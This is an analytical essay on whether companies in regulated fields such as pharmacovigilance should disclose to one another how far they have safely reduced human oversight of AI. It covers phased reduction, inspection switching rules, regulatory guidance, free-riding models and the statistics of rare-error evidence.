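# Sharing between companies of how far human oversight of AI has been safely reduced in regulated work

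## Oversight levels and how companies lower them in steps

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check its output, correct errors, and stop the system when something goes wrong. In regulated fields such as drug safety, medical imaging, banking and driverless transport, a company often starts by having a person check every output. This is slow and expensive, and it removes much of the benefit of using AI. If the results are good, the company reduces the checking in steps and keeps the option of restoring it.

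A company learns slowly, from its own cases, how far it can safely reduce human oversight of its AI. Other companies with similar systems are learning much the same thing at the same time, which raises the question of whether they should tell one another what level of oversight they have safely reached. Answering it first requires a common vocabulary, because two companies that both claim to have "a human in the loop" can be doing quite different things.

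### From checking everything to watching the system

An oversight level is how much of an AI system's work a person checks, when they check it, and what power they have to change or stop it. The definition includes timing and power because the share checked can be misleading on its own. If two companies each check a fifth of their AI's outputs, but one checks before the outputs take effect and the other at the end of the month, only the first can prevent mistakes in that fifth from taking effect.

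At the highest level of oversight, usually called human-in-the-loop, a person checks every output and must approve it before it takes effect. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, places restoring service after a failure at this level because an error can do major physical or social harm. In an electricity grid, software could propose which lines to reconnect, and an operator would have to approve each one.

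Under sampled review, a person checks a stated share of outputs instead of all of them. Software that looks for duplicates in a database of side-effect reports is a reasonable candidate. According to CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a duplicate that slips through has little or no consequence for patient safety, so a regular random sample may be enough to show whether the software still works. (CIOMS is the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, a Geneva body that writes guidance on drug safety. Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines.)

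A company can also have people review only flagged cases. An AI that translates foreign side-effect reports might send a report to a human translator when its confidence score is low and let the rest through. This focuses human review where the AI is more likely to make mistakes. But nobody checks the reports that the AI mistranslates with high confidence, so the company can't estimate how many there are. Also reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged reports would mostly fix this.

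At the lowest of these levels, known as human-on-the-loop, a person supervises the whole system and steps in when needed. Sharma and Pursiainen give predictive maintenance as a typical task. The AI predicts which equipment will need attention, and a supervisor can take over if it misreads a physical anomaly. They also describe full automation, with no routine human role, for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds. They say an operator may run several of these modes at once or switch between them. Oversight levels therefore apply to individual tasks, so "our company is at sampled review" is not a very informative claim.

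Moving from approving outputs to sampling them afterwards changes more than the percentage reviewed. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, and uses "oversight" for governance and for work after the event, which mostly detects and repairs failures. In these terms, a company that makes this change gives up control over every output outside the sample. Errors in those outputs take effect, and the sample only lets the company estimate how many there were.

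Oversight that is rated high on paper can also mean little in practice. Manheim and Homewood describe people approving outputs to tick a box, in processes designed without room for their judgement. Definitions can make this easier to hide. CIOMS takes its terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines, where human-in-the-loop means the *capability* for a person to intervene in every decision cycle. A company whose staff could intervene but hardly ever do might meet that definition, but it would fail a stricter one that requires a person to take part in each decision before it takes effect. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing companies.

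The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that human reviewers notice. CIOMS notes that people are more prone to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. As an AI improves and its errors become rarer, even a diligent reviewer who checks all of its work may well notice a smaller share of them.

### How a phased reduction works

A phased reduction is a planned, step-by-step move to a lower level of oversight. The company takes each step only after it has the evidence it said it would need, and it reverses the step if results worsen.

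In this example, the drug company and all numbers are invented. The company's AI processes 500 side-effect reports a week. It extracts the patient, the medicine and the reaction from each report and marks the case as serious or non-serious. Staff check all 500. The company tolerates a serious-error rate of 1 in 10,000, meaning one serious error per 10,000 cases the AI handles, counted before human correction. A serious error is one that could cause harm or a breach of rules, such as marking a life-threatening reaction as non-serious. At the tolerated rate, one would occur about every 20 weeks.

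Before it checks less, the company needs entry evidence, in this case a record from the period of full checking that supports an error rate no worse than 1 in 10,000. The rate has to be measured before human correction, because the finished case files reflect the work of both the AI and the staff, and very good staff could produce excellent files even with a poor AI. The company also has to allow for errors that its reviewers missed. One way is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. CIOMS suggests injecting simulated false outputs in a training environment to counter complacency, and the same exercise would give a rough catch rate.

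A company can measure an AI's performance best while people check all of its work. After the first reduction in checking, the company learns less from each week's work, so collecting evidence for a second reduction takes longer than it did for the first.

According to CIOMS, a company can reduce the frequency, amount or depth of human controls. The drug company might check a random 250 of the 500 weekly reports, or keep looking at all 500 but verify only the serious/non-serious mark. These options carry different risks. Since the worst errors are serious cases marked non-serious, a cautious first step would keep the checks on cases marked non-serious unchanged and reduce checking elsewhere.

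During the watch period that follows, the company holds the new level and compares results with the old ones before considering another step. How long this period should last depends on how quickly errors come to light. An error in a report that nobody checked may surface only when a doctor sends follow-up information or an inspector finds it, so a watch period shorter than that delay proves little. CIOMS advises that after any change to the AI, people should focus their checks on what changed and prioritize samples that bear on it.

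The last part is the rollback trigger, a result set in advance that returns the work to a higher oversight level. CIOMS gives an example that closely fits the invented company: if software that detects seriousness starts to miss serious cases, staff could review every case it marks as non-serious until they have understood and dealt with the problem. The company should set the trigger beforehand because, once an error has happened, some people will have a reason to call it a one-off.

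### Switching rules in factory inspection

Manufacturers and their customers have used formal rules for decades to decide when to inspect goods more or less closely. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from a batch of goods, or "lot", and accepts or refuses the whole lot based on the number of defects in the sample. The international standard is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, whose third edition ISO published in January 2026. Inspection starts at normal intensity and moves to reduced or tightened intensity depending on the results. The switching conditions below come from SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart that does not specify an edition.

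| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | The switching score reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails |
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to a full stop | Five lots fail during tightened inspection |

The switching score is a running total of points for good results. In the 1999 edition, a good lot added two or three points and a poor one reset the score to zero, so reaching 30 points took ten to fifteen good lots in a row. An older American military standard has a simpler rule: reduced inspection becomes possible after ten consecutive lots without a rejection, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*.

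The rules deliberately make lighter inspection harder to earn than to lose. A supplier needs ten or more good lots to earn it and loses it after a single bad one. ISO describes the move to tightened inspection as an automatic protection for the consumer, and lighter inspection as an incentive that the responsible authority may choose to offer. Applied to AI, this would mean that a return to closer oversight happens automatically, while a reduction needs someone's approval even when the numbers allow it. Under another American military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, inspection returns from tightened to normal only after five good lots and a correction of whatever caused the defects. This rule is worth copying because good results alone do not show that anyone has found the fault.

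In principle, the drug company could adopt these rules and treat each week's 500 reports as a lot, since ISO (2026) lists records and administrative procedures among the method's uses. Ten to fifteen good weeks would then allow lighter checking, which would end after one bad week.

The errors that matter most to the company are too rare for this method. An AI ten times worse than the company tolerates would still make no serious errors in about six weeks out of ten. Switching rules of this kind can guard against ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misspelt medicine, because these occur often enough to show up in a sample. The same structure can be used for rare, serious errors, but the numbers would have to change.

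The second limit is that ISO intends the method for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and wants users to apply it separately where producers or processes differ. A new version of the AI model is arguably a new process, which would restart the count. By the same logic, one company's good record does not earn another company lighter inspection. The 2026 edition adds a further step, skip-lot inspection, in which the inspector leaves randomly chosen lots uninspected. Both the producer and the product must qualify for this step, so the supplier still needs its own record first.

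### What regulated settings now ask for

The fullest guidance for drug safety is the CIOMS report, which a working group of regulators, companies and academics published in December 2025. It is a consensus document and is not legally binding. CIOMS recommends monitoring an AI system in proportion to the harm an undetected mistake could do. As a rule, some human oversight is always necessary, and a company that leaves people out of a process altogether should justify this with a risk assessment and have mitigation in place. Where the AI cannot match established human performance, the company must consider one or more manual steps, with a person fully in control of the final output. Monitoring should continue even when the AI does better than people, in case its performance slips.

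CIOMS says a company may begin very conservatively, with people reviewing a high percentage of outputs. As confidence grows, it may consider gradually reducing this review, based on indicators it has defined in advance and samples that experts have examined. It should document its criteria for stricter and lighter quality control, and review the arrangement at set intervals or whenever performance drops. On its project page, CIOMS Working Group XIV also warns against automation that pursues only efficiency and financial targets, since this could remove the value that people add.

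Although the report has tables of what to disclose about a model and its performance, its chapters on risk and oversight give no minimum period of full review, no sample size and no error rate at which to return to full review. Leaving these out is defensible because the tasks differ so much, but it means each company has to set its own thresholds with little to compare them against. This is where other companies' experience would be most useful.

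Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Sharma and Pursiainen summarise the requirements as built-in limits that the system cannot override, responsiveness to the human operator, and overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. They note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Under Article 14, oversight measures depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and there is no general share of outputs that people must check. Companies can therefore reduce oversight in phases, as long as the people in charge can still understand, override and stop the system.

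These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. It is less clear whether drug-safety AI counts as high-risk. CIOMS expects that companies will have to assess this case by case, with legal advice where appropriate.

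Financial supervisors can be more specific about where people must stay involved. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) describes the Bank of Thailand's 2025 AI risk-management policy, which requires human participation or human oversight whenever banks use AI for strategic functions, including approving credit, new accounts, and deposits, withdrawals or transfers. As described, the rule applies to the function, so a long clean record would not exempt a bank from it. The words "or human oversight" do seem to allow less than a person approving every loan.

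Kang, who works at a technology company, also proposes a switching rule for AI-written software in regulated firms. A type of task moves to lighter oversight after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5%, and approval from the compliance function. It returns to heavier oversight immediately after an anomaly, a security incident, a change in regulation or a widening of scope. Like the factory rules, this rule loosens oversight more slowly than it tightens it, but it is unusual in giving figures for the step. Twenty deployments is a short run, though, since a system that fails in one deployment out of ten would still have about a one in eight chance of producing twenty clean ones in a row. Kang also evaluated the rule only by analysis and modelling, so it is not evidence that the threshold is safe.

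### What practitioners said in 2026

The closest recent source on what organisations do in practice is *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with eighteen senior practitioners from telecoms, defence, car manufacturing, aviation, banking, energy, government and enterprise software. The interviews took place in March and April 2026 and covered generative AI in software engineering, so the findings apply to drug safety or medical imaging only by analogy. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it for variety and do not claim it is representative.

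The interview study sorted human oversight into five positions, from no systematic review to people who only set goals and limits. Human-in-the-loop was the default everywhere. Many interviewees expected a move to human-on-the-loop, but it was still the exception, and none described the most hands-off position as already in use.

The clearest account of a phased reduction came from an engineering consultant who works on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies. He wants people in the loop at the start. Once training has built confidence in the system, he said, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". He had also seen a team skip the entry evidence by extending a vehicle's autonomy without first re-running the controlled test cycle. In a test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and set off its own kill switch. He attributed the failure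 to the engineers bypassing the method rather than to autonomy itself. This is one anecdote, but it includes both a premature extension of autonomy and a shutdown trigger that worked.

Several of the others stay at full review for reasons that have little to do with error rates. The interviewee from a retail bank works under a corporate policy that requires a human in the loop for every AI system, and he accepts slower work in exchange for lower risk. In the defence case, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. An automotive architect whose target is no more than one failure in 100 million hours said that his field lacks the methods to show that a system meets it. A company's current level of oversight is therefore weak evidence of what would be safe, since a bank that checks everything may never have tested whether it could check less.

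How long to watch after each step down in oversight also varied with the work. A development lead in airline crew planning found AI most valuable in real-time recovery from disruptions, where feedback arrives in seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where feedback takes weeks. In drug safety, feedback probably takes closer to weeks than seconds.

Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives its AI has to match its means of checking and containing the system. Giving the AI too much authority produces risk, and checking it too much produces friction without benefit. They reject the idea that less human involvement is a sign of maturity.

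Rollback can also be difficult because it depends on having enough skilled reviewers. In the interviews, the retail banker reported that employees who hand their core thinking to AI lose the skill to judge what it produces. CIOMS expects drug-safety departments to depend less on large expert workforces as automation spreads. Both changes leave fewer people able to take over when a rollback trigger fires. If the drug company goes down to 250 checks a week and lets half of its reviewers go, it cannot return to 500 on the Monday after the trigger fires.

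## Reasons to disclose the level reached and reasons to keep it private

CIOMS leaves drug companies to decide when an AI's record is good enough for them to check less. Jason Bryant, who manages AI platforms at ArisGlobal, proposes one threshold in *Leap of fAIth* (Bryant, 2026). He suggests that a year of reliable data on one field of a side-effect report, such as the patient's age, should be enough for a company to check only the extractions that the AI marks as low-confidence. ArisGlobal sells drug-safety software and gains if customers expect it to save them a lot of checking. Bryant adds that regulators have not yet said whether they would accept this in practice.

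The burden he wants to reduce is real. Bryant writes in *Why AI Is Changing What Good Validation Looks Like* that a single report can have two or three hundred fields and that most organisations still check every one. At 500 reports a week, the invented drug company would have to make 100,000 to 150,000 checks. In *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, Bryant (2026) presents the twelve months as one possible reading of the CIOMS guidance and says that nobody has formalised it.

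Twelve months is an odd unit because companies handle very different numbers of reports. The invented company receives 26,000 a year, so an AI with exactly the tolerated rate of 1 serious error in 10,000 reports would make two or three a year. At a company with a tenth as many reports, an AI with ten times the error rate would make the same number.

Companies that have already reduced their checking could tell others how long they waited before doing so and what went wrong. Bryant does not propose this in any of the three articles; he has in mind a conversation between industry and regulators. No standing scheme for exchanging oversight levels appears to exist in other regulated fields either. The closest is the AI Consortium, which DIA, a life-science membership association, launched in 2025. A sponsored article, BioSpace's *How DIA Is Helping Regulators Turn AI Principles into Everyday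 Review Practice* (2026), describes it as a neutral, pre-competitive forum for regulators, companies, academics and technology providers. Its partners are mapping how regulators sort uses of AI by risk and how much human oversight suits each category. As described, the map would show what regulators consider appropriate, but not what level other companies have reached or which failures they had.

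### What companies could learn from one another

The simplest argument for disclosure is that it could reduce duplicated work. Companies in the same field use similar AI for similar tasks, and each pays for its own long period of full checking before it reduces oversight. If one company's results are informative about the others' systems, sharing them could save the industry time and money.

The law firm Sidley made an early version of this argument in *Pharmacovigilance Must Ready Itself for AI* (2023). Drug companies have to decide, for example, how to balance catching every real case against raising false alarms. Sidley thinks that they can answer such questions only by working together, and that existing experience can guide smaller and midsize companies.

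A company's record can help others decide what to test first. If three companies have found that their AI makes mistakes on reports that mention several medicines, a fourth can start its testing there. This is useful even if results do not transfer between companies, which is the usual objection. Sidley itself expects companies to adapt AI to each use case, with some trial and error.

Companies can probably learn more from each other's failures than from each other's successes. One bad week at one company shows that a certain kind of error is possible, and every other company can test for it immediately, whereas even a hundred good weeks would not show that another company's AI is safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives AI developers a selfish reason to share such warnings. One developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, so developers need some way of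 policing each other or sharing information to avoid catastrophic mistakes. The paper compares AI with commercial nuclear power, where the safety regime was reactive, and suggests that AI companies could act before they have an accident like the 1979 one at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania.

The strength of this reason depends on how readily the public blames a whole field for one company's error. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian plausibly hurts every operator, but one drug company's misfiled side-effect report probably does not hurt other drug companies much unless the consequences are dramatic.

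Companies can warn each other about failures without revealing how much they check, and those warnings would still be useful. But a reader would not know whether a reviewer missed the error or nobody checked that case. The difference matters because more checking of the same kind might help if nobody checked, but may not if a reviewer missed the error.

Another argument for disclosure is that it would give a reference point both to companies that check too much and to those that check too little. Bryant thinks many drug-safety teams still check everything out of instinct, "just to be sure". Such a team might learn that several similar companies stopped checking certain fields two years ago without trouble. The engineers who extended their underwater vehicle's autonomy without re-running the test cycle might have hesitated if they had known that other teams always re-ran it.

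However, a company cannot tell from a reference point alone whether it checks too much or too little. A company that checks more than the others may have riskier medicines. The benefits may also be uneven. Checking less saves money, so I would expect a cautious company's finance department to make more use of other companies' figures than a hasty company's would.

### What regulators could learn

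Regulators and companies are to some extent waiting for each other. Bryant considers regulators' acceptance crucial to reducing manual review, but regulators can hardly judge a level of oversight they have never seen in use. Disclosure could end this wait by showing them which levels companies use and with what results.

Companies can tell regulators the level they have reached without telling their competitors, and some of this already happens. PharmaTimes (2025) describes a voluntary programme that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched in 2024, in which organisations meet officials to discuss their use of AI in drug safety. Regulators also share information with each other. According to *AI in pharmacovigilance*, a presentation by the European Medicines Agency, the agency and the FDA began holding calls every two months in October 2023, partly to share experience and lessons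 from particular uses of AI.

I think this reply holds for what regulators themselves know, but other companies learn little from a private meeting. PharmaTimes says the FDA conversations help shape best practices, but they are non-binding, and a general best practice that emerges years later is a poor substitute for knowing what a similar company did.

Seeing what most companies do could also mislead a regulator. The retail bank in the interviews by Bosch and colleagues checks everything as a matter of policy. If most disclosures came from companies like it, full review would look like the industry's considered judgement, and the first company to review less would look reckless, even if it had good evidence. Disclosures would therefore have to include the reason for each level of oversight.

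### Who pays for the evidence

The main commercial argument for secrecy is that evidence about safe oversight is expensive to collect, and once a company discloses it, competitors can use it without paying. The company that paid would then lose its lead, so every company would have a reason to wait for someone else to go first, which economists call free-riding.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same argument about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. The organisation that builds a good benchmark pays for experts' time and for validation, while researchers, regulators, business customers and the public share the benefits. Once the benchmark is a public standard, its builder cannot stop anyone from using it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. Economic theory predicts that private companies will produce too little of such a "public good".

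An openly published disclosure would be a public good in this sense. However, a company has little need to build a benchmark for the rest of the world, whereas it needs evidence about its own AI before it can safely reduce human oversight. Much of the evidence would therefore exist anyway, and the main question is whether the company would share it.

A textbook model of competition shows when it would. Two companies sell the same service, each chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as the total rises. Before either company reduces its checking, the highest price that any customer would pay is 30 above the cost of one unit, and each unit sold lowers the price by 1. If each company makes the best choice it can given the other's choice, its profit is:

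profit = ((30 + 2 × own saving − rival's saving) ÷ 3)²

Suppose two companies have each discovered, on different tasks, how to lower their cost per unit by 3 by reducing checking. Either company could save another 3 per unit if it learned of the other's discovery.

| What the companies do | Company A's profit | Company B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither discloses | 121 | 121 |
| Both disclose | 144 | 144 |
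| Only A discloses | 100 | 169 |

Companies A and B each earn more if both disclose their discoveries (144) than if neither does (121). But each earns more by keeping quiet, whatever the other does: 169 instead of 144 if the other discloses, and 121 instead of 100 if it doesn't. So the model predicts that neither will disclose without some way of making disclosure mutual.

Free-riding can also reduce how much evidence companies collect. Suppose now that neither company has discovered anything, so each earns 100, and A is considering a study that would reveal one saving of 3. If A can keep the result secret, its profit rises by 44 and B's falls by 19. If A has to disclose it, each company's profit rises by 21. A study that costs 30 is therefore worth doing for A if the result stays secret, but not if A has to disclose it and pay the full cost. Skipping the study would be a waste, because a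 disclosed result is worth 42 to the two companies together, compared with 25 for a secret one. If they split the cost, each would pay 15 for a gain of 21. A rule that requires disclosure but not cost-sharing could therefore leave an industry with less evidence than before.

One response is to give disclosures only to companies that contribute their own. In the first example, a company would then have to choose between exchanging (144) and staying out (121), and the tempting 169 would no longer be available. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for scientific publishing by AI agents, in which the agents' operators would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them when they submit papers. Someone would also have to judge whether companies' disclosures are adequate, because otherwise a company could submit two vague pages and read everyone else's detailed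 reports.

How much a company loses by disclosing depends on how directly it competes with the companies that read the disclosure. If they sell to different customers, the discloser loses almost nothing, because a reader's savings don't help it take the discloser's business. This may be roughly true of companies that make different medicines, since processing side-effect reports is probably a small part of a medicine's cost. Contractors that process such reports for a fee compete much more directly on that cost. Driverless taxi companies in the same city likewise compete on the cost of supervision if they pay people to supervise the cars remotely.

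The model also leaves out harm from competitors' mistakes. If a careless competitor could damage the whole field, a concern *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* raises about AI developers, then a company has a reason to help that competitor avoid them. In the table, A gives up 21 or 25 by disclosing, depending on what B does. If B's ignorance exposed A to an expected loss greater than 25, A would do better to disclose even if B never gave anything back. This condition seems more likely to hold for a warning about a dangerous failure than for a tip about saving money, so a company might reasonably share such warnings widely but share money-saving tips only in an exchange.

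Exchanging this information between competitors also raises antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) predicts that good-faith sharing will improve safety and suggests an antitrust exemption for AI developers, modelled on the one in US cybersecurity law.

### The lowest published level as a target

One reason to keep the level private is the risk that other companies will aim for the lowest level anyone publishes, whether or not it suits them. A manager who reads that a competitor checks only a tenth of its AI's output may ask why her own department still checks everything. She could easily adopt the same figure, but would find it harder to reproduce the evidence behind it. Checking less also saves money immediately, while any harm comes later.

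This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people treat it as a target. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies the law in a simulated market for AI systems. The simulation had six AI providers, an evaluator that tests their systems, a regulator, the media, four types of funders and 51 groups of consumers. Each run covered 40 simulated months, one per round. In some runs, language models made the strategic decisions of the providers, the regulator and the funders, and in others fixed rules did. The market itself always followed fixed rules.

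Each simulated AI had six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Each benchmark weighted these abilities, and consumers needed a somewhat different mix. The researchers measured the gap between an AI's published score on a benchmark and how well it served the consumers whose needs were closest to that benchmark. A large positive gap meant that the score overstated how well the AI served them.

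They then varied how much of the benchmarks the evaluator published. Providers cannot aim as precisely at a test they have not seen. When the evaluator moved from fully public to fully private benchmarks, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks in the language-model runs and on 9 of 13 in the rule-based runs. But it grew on three benchmarks in all ten language-model runs. The simulation's private tests weighted abilities slightly differently from the public ones, and on these three the change moved credit towards abilities in which providers were already strong, so scores rose although the AI served consumers no better. The private version of a clinical reasoning benchmark, for example, gave more credit for general reasoning and less for medical knowledge.

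The study by Dave and colleagues frames AI evaluation as a public good, but its simulation did not test whether companies contribute or free-ride. They describe how to add a rule forcing companies to disclose internal information, but did not simulate it. They treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it is unclear how the mechanism would work where a regulator like the FDA controls access to the market. The simulation is therefore not direct evidence about oversight levels in drug safety.

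I think their account of when a gap arises does carry over. A gap arises when a measure differs from what people need and companies discover they can improve the measure faster than they can meet the need. The share of outputs that a company checks fits this description uncomfortably well. Patients need the company to miss very few serious cases. A manager can halve the share checked by sending an email, but improving the AI enough to meet that need may take a year.

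Defenders of disclosure reply that companies should never publish the level alone. Publishing the serious-error rate, the catch rate and any rollbacks with it makes it harder to treat the level as an achievement, although a hurried executive can still look only at the level. Defenders also argue that targets will appear even if companies disclose nothing. Drug companies looking for a figure today can find Bryant's twelve months, which comes from a vendor and isn't supported by published error data in any of his three articles. Even a few honest disclosures would be better than relying on that figure.

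Restricting who can see the levels might also help, since a figure is less useful for showing off if customers and investors never see it. The benefit may be limited, though, because in the simulation, withholding the test reduced the problem on most benchmarks and made it worse on a few.

### Failures that companies leave out

Companies like to report successes. If those that safely reduced checking publish their results and those that had to restore it stay silent, the combined published error rate will be lower than the true one, and readers will reduce checking too far. Such selective disclosure could do more harm than silence, because a company that has seen no results knows that it lacks information.

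In Dave and colleagues' simulation, a provider's new score replaces its published one only if it is better, a rule they chose to imitate how companies report in public. The simulation also illustrates why companies might report this way. In one run, a critical incident reduced the market leader's share by 36 percentage points in a single month. The number depends on the model's assumptions, but a company that fears even a fraction of that loss has a motive to keep quiet, and fear of liability adds another.

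In November 2024 the driverless-car company Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. Cruise was reporting to an authority that could punish it, whereas a voluntary report to competitors would usually have weaker safeguards against false claims.

Other industries have addressed this problem by making reporting compulsory. Dave and colleagues cite civil aviation, where European law requires organisations to report safety occurrences and provides for sharing the information between organisations and authorities. They call the analogy imperfect, partly because AI changes quickly and people disagree more about what to measure. A voluntary exchange could adopt part of this approach by asking each company to list every rollback and every known serious error since it lowered its oversight. Leaving one out would then be a false statement,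 which a company's lawyers are likely to take more seriously than an omission when no full list was requested.

Compulsory reporting would not reveal failures that the company never noticed. A company that checks 5% of its outputs will normally find fewer errors than one that checks all of them, even if its AI is worse, and it may honestly report none. Bryant similarly argues that the presence of reviewers is evidence of safety only if the company also measures whether they catch what matters. A report of no errors is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also discloses how thoroughly it checked.

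### Different settings and shared mistakes

Suppose two drug companies use the same software and both check 20% of its extractions. One sells a painkiller whose side effects doctors have known for decades. The other has just launched a new drug, and a few misfiled reports could hide the first sign of an unknown harm. The same level of oversight may be safe at the first company and dangerous at the second.

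CIOMS's account of risk supports this objection to disclosure, because two companies could report the same percentage and still differ on any of the factors that CIOMS says affect risk. One factor is the technology, including how mature it is and whether it keeps changing during use. Another is the context, and CIOMS lists novel substances, clinical-trial cases and public-health emergencies as high-risk examples. Risk also depends on how much a decision relies on the AI's output rather than other information, and on how easily people would detect a mistake.

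A disclosed level can also go out of date. Bryant notes that a model that appears unchanged may have a new prompt or version behind it. The level a company disclosed in January may describe a system it no longer uses in June.

I find this objection convincing as a reason not to copy another company's level, but less so as a reason to keep levels secret. A company can describe the medicine, the task, the software version and the date, and readers can decide whether their own case is similar. But each added detail also makes the company easier to identify and reveals more of how it works, and a company that shares only what it is comfortable sharing may leave out details that readers need.

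The last argument for secrecy is that companies relying on the same disclosure can all miss the same flaw. Suppose ten companies each run their own trial, and each trial has an independent 10% chance of missing a certain dangerous flaw. On average, one company misses it, and the others can warn that company. If nine companies instead skip their trials and copy the first, the average is still one, but there is now a 10% chance that all ten miss the flaw and nobody can give the warning. This is worse for drug safety, because CIOMS's worst case is detecting a very serious signal late, when masses of patients have already taken the medicine.

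Companies should use disclosures to plan their own trials, not to replace them, so that they keep most of the benefit of ten separate attempts to find the flaw. Some probably won't, because much of the saving comes from skipping the trial. On the other hand, companies that buy the same AI model from the same vendor may already share its flaws without knowing it. Disclosures that name the model and version would show them how many others depend on it.

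## How pooled experience shortens the wait for evidence

Companies that run the same AI model share its flaws, but each case that one company checks is also evidence about the others' systems. The time this could save depends on how long each company would wait for enough evidence on its own, which is more than a year for rare, serious errors.

### The rule of three

If the invented drug company checks some reports and finds no serious errors, the AI may still make them. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, it would get through a week's 500 reports without a serious error about 95% of the time, so one clean week is very weak evidence that it never makes one.

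To work out how many clean cases are enough, call the true error rate p and the number of checked cases n. Each case is free of serious errors with probability 1 − p. If errors occur independently, all n cases are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is almost exactly e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718, and it falls to 5% when p × n reaches about 3. This gives:

upper bound on the error rate = 3 ÷ n

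Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were above the bound, the company would have had less than a 5% chance of a record this clean.

To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 checked cases without a serious error. At 500 cases a week, that takes 60 weeks of full checking.

Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch 80% of them, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (0.8 × n), and the company needs 37,500 cases, or 75 weeks. If they catch only 50%, it needs 120 weeks.

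Even this is the best case, because it assumes that the reviewers find no errors. Each error they find raises the bound, and the company has to check more cases to bring it back down. As before, the table assumes that reviewers would catch any error in the cases they check.

| Serious errors found | Upper bound | Cases needed | Weeks at 500 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ n | 30,000 | 60 |
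| 1 | 4.74 ÷ n | 47,400 | 95 |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ n | 63,000 | 126 |
| 3 | 7.75 ÷ n | 77,500 | 155 |

A good AI can easily end up in the lower rows. If it makes half as many serious errors as the company tolerates, it would average 1.5 in 30,000 cases and have only a 22% chance of making none. The company would probably keep checking everything for about two years, even though its AI was safe enough from the start.

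If the company applied Bryant's twelve months to serious errors, a year with none would still give a bound of 11.5 in 100,000, slightly above the company's limit of 10 in 100,000.

Software errors are often correlated, which makes the true bound higher than the formula gives. Suppose reports arrive in groups of ten so alike that the AI gets all ten right or all ten wrong, perhaps because one clinic always fills in the same form in the same way. Then 30,000 reports amount to only 3,000 separate tests, and the bound is ten times higher.

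### Six companies with the same AI

If six identical companies pool their results, they check 3,000 cases a week between them and reach 30,000 in 10 weeks instead of 60. Each company also does less work, fully checking 5,000 cases before the first reduction instead of 30,000. With a catch rate of 80%, pooling shortens the wait from 75 weeks to 12.5.

Pooling could matter even more if the software changes often. Suppose the vendor replaces the model every six months and each new version restarts the count. The company would get only 13,000 cases per version, for a bound of 23 in 100,000 at best, and could never show on its own that any version meets its limit. The six companies together would get 78,000 cases per version, enough for a bound of 3.8 in 100,000.

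Restarting the count after retraining is a reasonable policy. Ball and Dal Pan (2022) say in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* that a system needs formal validation each time it is retrained. Both work at the FDA, though the article does not commit the agency to any particular threshold.

Adding more companies doesn't shorten every kind of waiting. If doctors take three months to send the follow-up information that exposes an error, six companies will still wait three months for it. Ten weeks may also miss conditions that sixty weeks would include, such as a flu season or the launch of a new medicine. So the companies could have good reason to keep checking even if they have enough cases after ten weeks.

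The bigger difficulty is that the companies would need the same model version and settings, similar reports, and the same definition of a serious error. They would also need to do the same task, because performance on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another. Ball and Dal Pan describe an industry test of AI on several parts of report processing and compare the results by F1 score. This score combines the share of relevant items the AI finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect system scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.36 for finding the sentences that describe the side effect to 0.91 for identifying the reporter's occupation. These results are too old to indicate what current AI can do, but such a wide range within one workflow is a good reason to pool results task by task.

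Pooling companies that differ can also hide a bad one. If five companies have a serious-error rate of 2 in 100,000 and a sixth has a rate of 50 in 100,000, their average is 10 in 100,000. The group just meets the limit, even though the sixth company's rate is five times the limit.

### When the companies differ

A company can still learn from others whose error rates differ from its own, as long as it treats their results as a guide to what rates are likely. It then checks some of its own cases to estimate its actual rate.

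Suppose earlier disclosures show that error rates at similar companies average 5 in 100,000 and follow an exponential distribution, so many companies have low rates and a few have much higher ones. About 63% have below-average rates, and about one in seven is above the limit of 10 in 100,000. A new company that knows only that it resembles the others would therefore take about a one-in-seven risk of exceeding the limit if it reduced its checking immediately.

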